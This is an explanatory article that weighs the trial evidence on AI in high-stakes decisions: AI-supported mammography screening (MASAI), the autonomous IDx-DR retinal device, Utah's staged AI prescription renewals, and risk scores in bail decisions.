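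Transpara, a commercial AI system, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but read each mammogram without the marks before switching them on. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists always made the final decision, and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

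The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so it is unlikely that one group had better readers. The software failed to score 0.7% of the mammograms in the AI group, and these were read the usual way. The researchers still counted them in the AI group, so the results include the effect of such failures.

### What the trial was designed to establish

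The primary endpoint was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Their rate is also a useful check on the number of cancers found, because a programme can raise that number by detecting growths that would never have caused harm. No reader could prevent all interval cancers, because only 20–30% show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, according to studies that Lång and colleagues cite.

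MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it had to show that the new pathway was not worse by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reduction in radiologists' work. At the control group's rate, this would allow about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women.

The table combines the final results with earlier figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

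| | AI-supported pathway | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set, so the pathway passed their test. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval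 cancers (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a descriptive result.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it was a secondary outcome, and the researchers had sized the trial for the interval cancer rate. The fall in readings follows almost directly from the pathway's rules, since only 7.2% of the mammograms in the AI group scored 10. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated that, at 50 mammograms an hour, the readings avoided among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

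### The extra cancers

If interval cancers count as missed, the AI-supported pathway found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) and the two radiologists found 262 of 355 (73.8%). If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest comes from having fewer interval cancers.

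Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening therefore would not have shown up as interval cancers during the follow-up period. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round or later, and finding them early could make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm.

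The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found three low-grade ductal carcinomas in situ in each group, so the AI-supported pathway did not add to the findings most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in tumours of 20 millimetres or less. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, and these tend to grow slowly. The next screening round should help show whether the pathway found dangerous cancers early. If it did, fewer advanced cancers should appear among the women who went through it.

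### Sorting, scores and marks

The AI pathway changed several things at once, and the trial did not test them separately. The number of readers cannot explain the extra cancers found, because no mammogram had more initial readers than it would have had in the control group, and most had one fewer. The gain more likely came from the information the radiologists received: the scores, the marks and the instruction about the highest 1%.

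Lång and colleagues meant the scores to influence the radiologists. Among the first 80,000 women, one in 14 mammograms with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 200 in the control group. A radiologist who knows that cancer is this common among high-scoring mammograms has good reason to search them harder and to recall women on weaker evidence. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should likewise reduce false alarms. Older mammography software didn't give radiologists this guidance, and they had to dismiss thousands of useless marks.

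The radiologists applied their own judgment to the AI's scores. They recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI group, although 7.2% had a score of 10. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. This selectiveness kept false alarms almost level with those in the control group.

To separate the effects, researchers would need more groups, such as one with sorting but no marks and another with marks but two readers for every mammogram. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss resembles the second. When both readers had AI support, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, which suggests that AI can help radiologists find more cancers even when two of them still read every mammogram. But the researchers compared these women with earlier patients instead of assigning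 them at random. Studies in Stockholm and Hungary that added AI to a single radiologist's reading found only 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists did, compared with 29% in MASAI. Both studies used AI differently from MASAI, and the Stockholm study also used a different product.

The advantage in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn, however, that good results might lead to over-reliance on the AI in the long run.

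### How the AI would have done alone

During the trial, the researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms. They had scores for the AI group, but the radiologists saw those scores, which affected which cancers they found. Of the 244 cancers found in the AI group among the first 80,000 women, 208 had a score of 10, 30 had a score of 8 or 9, and 6 had a score of 1 to 7. These figures omit any low-scoring cancer that the single reader missed.

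Retrospective studies of the same version of Transpara avoid part of this problem because they use mammograms that radiologists had read without it. Lång and colleagues report that, in these studies, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers scored 10. Applying 87% and 45% to the control group in MASAI gives a rough sensitivity of 76%, slightly above the 73.8% that two radiologists achieved. But recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant about 3,800 recalls in a group that size, instead of 1,027. Recalling only the women with the highest 1% of scores would have meant far fewer, but among the first 80,000 women only 55.7% of the cancers found at screening had scores that high.

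A high score also does not prove that the AI found the cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers after three-dimensional mammography, an AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A test that used only the overall score could count some of those 11 as successes, although a radiologist who checked the marked area would find no cancer there.

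Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in Denmark using Lunit's Insight, another commercial system. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, they ran it on 249,402 stored mammograms from one region's screening programme and set its threshold to match the first reader's specificity.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
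|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.6% | 97.7% |
| First radiologist | 63.5% | 97.7% |
| Two radiologists, with a third if they disagreed | 74.0% | 97.8% |

The AI would pass a test of parity with the first radiologist but fail one with the programme's actual practice, because its sensitivity was 11 percentage points lower than the programme's. It flagged more of the 558 interval cancers than the first radiologist did (117 compared with 39), but fewer of the cancers that the programme had found at screening. Both differences arise partly because the radiologists' own decisions determined which cancers were found at screening and which became interval cancers.

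In Stockholm, an earlier version of the same product did almost as well as two radiologists. The study, ScreenTrustCAD, followed 55,581 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But the AI worked alone only for the first reading. Hernström and colleagues explain that mammograms it flagged went to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists could see its output. The result supports using the AI as the only initial reader, with radiologists still deciding whom to recall.

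Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the MASAI researchers are now running their AI on the control group's mammograms (despite the headline, the article reports a lower rate of interval cancers). This analysis would compare the AI alone with two radiologists who had not seen its scores. Until it is complete, MASAI offers little evidence for or against removing the radiologist. Gommers says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

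### Other programmes, staff and software

MASAI's radiologists did all their reading at one unit in Malmö, on images from one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone in the AI group. A programme with less experienced staff might lose more by removing the second reader. Swedish radiologists also recall few women. The control group had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, while the American radiologists in Fenton's study had 98 even before they adopted detection software. The same scores and marks could affect Swedish and American radiologists differently.

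Programmes with one reader, as is usual in the United States, could not save work by removing a second, but AI might still help them find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's single-reader programme. Cancer detection was 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. The review also gives an average effect for AI-STREAM, ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI, but advises against using it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

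The AI's accuracy can also vary between places. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, another system's specificity ranged from 89.2% to 96.1% across sites and machines, or from 108 to 39 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Transpara's manufacturer had set it to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but in MASAI 7.2% received that score. Where more mammograms score 10, more need two readers and the pathway saves less work.

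Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and Lång says it only requires integrating software into existing computer systems. But a region that installs the software without the rules on reading order, recalls and experience would be using a pathway MASAI did not test. The software has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of an AI model, the same version number as the system in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

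Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could rescore them with later versions of the AI software. Rescoring would show which women a new version would send to two radiologists, but not how the radiologists would respond, so a large change could require another trial.

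## Diabetic eye screening: an AI approved to decide without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device whose result no clinician has to interpret, whereas in the Swedish trial a radiologist still read every mammogram. The device, since renamed LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and so needs to see a specialist. Other patients need another examination in a year.

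The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits the device to adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The device is meant for ordinary doctors' offices, where there may be nobody qualified to read the images. It would therefore make little sense to test whether the device improves a reader's performance, as reader studies of mammography aids do.

### A fixed standard instead of a contest with doctors

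*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices in 2017. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

Staff at each practice photographed the patients' eyes for the AI. A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that shows swelling. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the second set of pictures by majority vote, without seeing the AI's output.

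| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| Patients with readable images | | | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues present 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity as the endpoints, but their statistical test used the lower figures. Measured sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extends below that, so the trial established that the AI finds well over 75% of cases but didn't establish that it finds more than 85%. It did establish that specificity was above both levels. The AI missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

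Abràmoff and colleagues did not test clinicians alongside the AI, but they cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. The AI found 87%, but the earlier figures come from different patients and vary too much to provide a reliable human benchmark.

A fixed threshold avoids that problem, and it does not become easier to pass where local doctors perform poorly. But it does not show whether the device is better than the care it replaces. If ophthalmologists usually found 95% of cases, a device that found 87% could pass and still miss more disease than they would among the patients it examined. A device that found 70% would fail even if ophthalmologists found only 34%.

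### The people around the decision

The AI's accuracy depended partly on the person taking the pictures. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. The software checked each picture and prompted them to retake it when necessary. About 65% of patients needed only one set of pictures, while some needed up to five retries. Nearly a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils.

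An almost identical version of the AI had 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% partly to the less experienced photographers and partly to the stricter standard. In the laboratory, the experts had judged the same images as the AI, so they could not find disease that those images did not show. The trial in doctors' offices was a better test for approval because it included the people who would take the photographs for the AI.

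The AI could not read the images of 33 patients, even after repeated attempts, and 10 of these patients had more than mild disease. The main results exclude all 33. If practices referred all of them to a specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with more than mild disease would reach one, a sensitivity of 88.0%, but specificity would fall from the observed 89.5% to 86.3%. If practices referred none of them, sensitivity would be 83.2%. The accuracy of the whole service therefore depends on a rule for unreadable images that is not part of the algorithm.

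A specialist also has to examine everyone the AI refers before they receive treatment, which limits the harm from false alarms. Patients with a negative result don't get this check. The device does not look for other eye diseases either. The reading centre noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients, and the AI did not refer six of them. An eye doctor examining those six for retinopathy might have noticed the enlarged cup.

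### From a correct result to treatment

During the trial the AI's outputs went to a research contractor, and the practices never saw them. The trial could therefore measure accuracy but not whether patients with a positive result went to a specialist. Patients benefit only if they have the screening, the AI detects the disease and they then get treatment:

**share of cases reaching a specialist = share screened × sensitivity × share of referred patients who attend**

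The case for IDx-DR rests largely on how many patients get screened. 24x7's *FDA Approves First Self-Sufficient AI-Powered Medical Device* quotes an FDA official as saying that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease. If half of the 1,000 see an eye doctor who never misses a case, 50 get a diagnosis. If a practice screens all 1,000 with the AI instead, it correctly refers 87, but at least 50 of those 87 (about 57%) must go to the follow-up appointment for as many patients to be diagnosed.

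Attendance at that level is plausible but not certain. Someone who has just had a positive test has a stronger reason to see a specialist than someone due for a routine check. But the cost, distance or lack of time that kept patients from their yearly visit could also keep them from seeing the specialist. Either way, with the AI's specificity of 90.7%, specialists would see at most 171 of the 1,000 patients instead of 500.

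*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the randomised ACCESS trial, in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. That figure counts examinations, not follow-up visits to a specialist. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials in which a later device, AEYE-DS, also had to meet a reading centre's standard. An approver who wanted evidence of benefit to patients would also need attendance and treatment figures.

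### Normal chest X-rays and the radiologists' objection

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European CE mark in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists read the rest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a similar division of work for CheXpert, in which the AI decided alone when it put the probability of a finding near zero.

With this division, the dangerous error is an abnormal X-ray that the software reports as normal, because no radiologist will look at it. Sensitivity alone is a poor guide to how common such errors are. If software with 99% sensitivity clears a quarter of normal X-rays, then in a hospital where 600 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, it would clear 100 normal ones and 6 abnormal ones, so about one in 18 of its normal reports would be wrong. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 are abnormal, it would clear 225 normal ones and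 one abnormal one. An approver would need to know where hospitals plan to use the software and how serious the missed findings are.

Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* describes a 2020 letter in which the American College of Radiology and RSNA opposed this kind of software, explicitly including algorithms that identify normal examinations. The societies argued that AI often performs poorly on new groups of patients, that scanners vary widely, and that nobody had a reliable way to check an algorithm's performance over time. They wanted autonomous AI to be as safe as the physicians it replaced, including in how it used context and noticed secondary findings. They asked the FDA to wait until hospitals had used approved algorithms widely under supervision.

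IDx-DR avoids some of these difficulties because it checks for one disease in images from one type of camera, whereas software that declares a chest X-ray normal has to rule out every disease. The societies did support some autonomous software, such as programs that measure emphysema or bone loss on scans taken for other reasons. Those programs would add findings to a radiologist's report without replacing the radiologist.

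The college's position seems to have changed little. In its 2026 comments on Harrison.ai's petition, it still described imaging AI as an aid, although the petition did not concern autonomous devices.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah instead starts an AI under full supervision and allows it more autonomy in stages. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs.

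State and federal laws do not technically allow an AI to refill prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. A doctor first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after the AI has issued them, and finally checks only a random sample. The first phase covers 250 patients and the second another 1,000, according to a summary by Healthesystems. Doctronic's founders, however, told Fierce Healthcare that the second phase involves checking only 10% of cases.

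Before the launch, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's founders were among the study's authors, and critics told Axios, in *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), that the treatment figure had not been peer reviewed. That figure also comes from a different task, since choosing an urgent-care treatment does not test whether the AI notices that a long-term medicine has become unsafe.

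Doctors agreed with the AI less often once it began handling renewals. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the AI passed a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctor agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought the AI was too cautious.

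A higher figure of 97% counts the renewals that either of two doctors approved. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the agreement rate. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and the second approved about 6 of the other 9. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 91 and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83.

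The state's slides, *Healthcare AI*, provide a better benchmark. They report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so by that measure the AI matched a second doctor. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and were judging a recommendation the AI had already made, so anchoring could have raised their agreement. The Wisconsin experts who graded the retinal images did not know the AI's answer. Utah's reviewers also relied on the information the AI had collected. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might approve the renewal without knowing about the symptom, just as the AI had.

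About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious incident. Because a doctor had approved every renewal in this first phase, that record shows how safe the doctor and the AI were together. The evidence about the AI alone comes from the recommendations that doctors stopped, which Doctronic's analyses rated as a minor-to-moderate risk at most.

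Even a perfect first phase could miss rare dangers. If doctors found no dangerous recommendations among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If they found none among 1,250 patients, that limit would fall to about 0.24%, or one patient in 400. An approver has to decide whether that is low enough before letting most renewals go out unchecked.

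In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme and complained that they had learned of it only after it began. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. This safeguard addresses the objection to the first phase but not to the third. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

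As of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every Doctronic renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah has also removed two drugs from the list. But the state has extended the staged approach to first prescriptions. Under a new pilot, an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then checks at least 10% each month.

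### When the alternative is no doctor

Supporters of autonomous AI answer the doctors' objections by arguing that many patients have no doctor available. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035 and says that training is not producing replacements fast enough. On this view, the societies make the wrong comparison when they demand that AI be as safe as a physician. For someone who would otherwise have no eye examination, a device that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement, even if a specialist would find more.

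The reply is strongest for eye screening, where half of patients miss the yearly visit. It is weaker for a hospital chest X-ray that a radiologist would otherwise read, because the usual alternative to the AI is a later report rather than no report. In that case, the approver would have to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from more missed findings.

The licensing board and Doctronic disagree about how doctors renew prescriptions now. The board says that each renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The AI replaces a medical review if the board is right, but its questions could make renewals safer than they are now if Doctronic is right. Doctors' agreement with the AI cannot settle this,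 because it does not measure the quality of ordinary renewals. Utah could find out by randomly assigning patients to the AI or to their usual prescriber and comparing missed doses, harmful interactions and hospital visits.

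## Bail decisions: a case where the AI alone did worse than the judge

If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The experts who graded the retinal photographs, by contrast, could check every patient, whatever the AI had decided. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these unknown outcomes in an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk score did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, and the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail.

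### The score and the decision

After an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge, holds a first hearing. The judge can grant a *signature bond*, which requires no money, or set *cash bail*, which the person must deposit to go free. This choice does not fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay the bail and some with a signature bond remain in custody when immigration or other authorities want them held.

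The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local policy and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues count the PSA as AI in the broad sense of a data-driven algorithm.

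From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county gave the judge the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not the final result. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases without the PSA and 25% of cases with it. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the PSA recommended it in 36%.

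### Two errors, one of them invisible

The judge can make two kinds of error. A *missed risk* is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. *Unnecessary bail* is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if given a signature bond. The researchers can count missed risks but cannot tell which bail decisions were unnecessary.

The same gap prevents researchers from simply scoring the PSA alone. They can mark the judge's decision and the PSA's recommendation only in cases where the judge granted a signature bond, because those are the only cases where they know what happened next. Leaving out the cases where the judge set bail would bias the score, because the judge may have done so for reasons that do not appear in the records. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

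Randomising the advice solves part of it. The table shows 200 invented hearings, half of them with the PSA.

| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision and what followed | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond, no new arrest | 47 | 49 |
| Signature bond | Signature bond, new arrest | 8 | 10 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail, answer unknown | 8 | 4 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond, no new arrest | 15 | 14 |
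| Cash bail | Signature bond, new arrest | 5 | 3 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail, answer unknown | 17 | 20 |

The judge missed 13 risks in each group. To compare unnecessary bail, let *N* be the number of people in each group who would not be arrested again if released on a signature bond. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups. The judge alone gave signature bonds to 62 of these people, so *N* − 62 got unnecessary bail. With the PSA, the judge gave them to 63, so *N* − 63 did. Nobody knows *N*, but the difference is one person for any *N*. In this example, the PSA prevented one error per 100 hearings.

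No hearing used the PSA alone, but its errors would differ from the judge's only where the two disagreed. In the first group, the judge granted signature bonds to 20 people for whom the PSA recommended bail. The PSA would have been wrong about the 15 who had no new arrest and right about the other 5, which is a net 10 more errors than the judge. The judge set bail for another 8 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond. The PSA could be right about anywhere from none to all of these 8, so in total it would make between 2 and 18 more errors than the judge.

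The second group narrows this range. The PSA recommended a signature bond for 63 people in each group. In the second group, 10 of them had a new arrest, 49 did not and the outcomes of 4 are unknown, so between 10 and 14 of the 63 would have a new arrest on a signature bond. The same should hold in the first group, where 8 people are known to have had a new arrest. The 8 people there with unknown outcomes must therefore include between 2 and 6 who would have a new arrest. On these 8, the PSA makes between 4 fewer and 4 more errors than the judge, so in total it makes 6 to 14 more errors than the judge.

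The real analysis also has to allow for chance differences between the groups, and it assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge warned defendants about their high scores and this changed their behaviour, the comparison would be invalid.

### Little change with the score, more bail under the score alone

In the real data, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the judge's missed risks, unnecessary bail or total errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise.

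The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), shows that judges responded to the score. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. An increase in bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of all the people in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

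Following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. The rate of missed risks did not differ significantly. For non-white arrestees, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's, although race is not an input.

The method needs only a recommendation for each case, so it can also test a rule that no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to decide each case as a Dane County judge. Llama 3 would also have imposed more unnecessary bail than the real judge. A newer model might do better, and researchers could test one on the same records without new hearings.

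The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to provide it only when both risk ratings are relatively high and the violence flag is on. Even this would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### How bad is unnecessary bail?

So far each error has counted equally. If unnecessary bail is *c* times as bad as a missed risk, the quantity to minimise is:

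**missed risks + *c* × unnecessary bail**

In the invented hearings, the PSA alone at best misses 3 fewer risks than the judge but imposes 9 more unnecessary bails. At worst, it misses 1 more risk and imposes 13 more unnecessary bails. If *c* is above one third, the judge does better in both cases. If *c* is lower, the PSA might do better, but the data are not enough to tell.

The real results have the same form. The table gives the value of *c* from which the data favour the judge over the PSA alone. The figure for new arrests comes from the published study, and the other two come from a preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

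| Outcome that bail should prevent | Share of cases with that outcome | Data favour the judge if *c* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 25% | 1.78 |
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 |
| New arrest for violent crime | 5% | 0.35 |

Below these values, the data favour neither the judge nor the PSA alone. The researchers tried values of *c* from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the PSA alone. They say the judge is preferable when the two errors are about equally bad, but if they are exactly equally bad, the data support this only for violent crime. Someone who considers a new arrest worse than unnecessary bail could reasonably call the overall comparison undecided.

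The judge's advantage on violent crime is also less impressive than it looks. Only about 5% of people have a new arrest for violence, so most bail is unnecessary by that measure, and whoever sets less bail will usually make fewer errors. The judge set less bail than the PSA recommended, though probably while considering other risks too.

These calculations treat bail as correct for anyone who would have a new arrest on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the experiment, instead separated people whose misconduct bail would prevent from those who would or would not offend regardless of bail. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail would prevent misconduct by only about 5% of people in Dane County. If so, even a perfect predictor could barely have reduced arrests, because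 the bail decision rarely changed whether someone offended.

The county planned to supply the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Judges who overrode a more accurate algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favourable view of judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where every judge saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

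Judges may override an algorithm because they are more lenient or because they disagree with it about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest.

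Some of those 80 would be people the judge had detained, so again we don't know what they would have done if released. The city's rota assigned similar cases to different judges, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Their cases show how people below that score behave when released. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone.

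Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points). On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm (standard error 0.5). About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though this estimate is less certain (standard error 14.1 points). The main result does not depend heavily on extending the line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They repeat the 90% figure in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the study.

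The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference lay in which individuals they chose. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

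### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is the threshold. The Dane County analysis tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which called for bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate. The same algorithm can do worse than a judge on the first test but better on the second. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would have a new arrest, and that an algorithm gives exactly those 20 the highest scores but recommends bail for the top 40. It makes 20 errors. A judge who sets bail for 20 people and is right about 12 makes 16 errors, setting bail for 8 people who would not have a new arrest and releasing 8 who would. If the algorithm also recommended bail for only 20 people, it would make no errors.

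When the release rates match, the comparison also no longer depends on *c*. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each release 83 of 100 defendants, and the judge's 83 include two more who commit misconduct. The judge must then have detained two more who would not have committed any, so the algorithm makes fewer errors of both kinds. A court that adopted the algorithm would still have to choose a threshold, which determines how many unnecessary detentions it accepts for each offence prevented.

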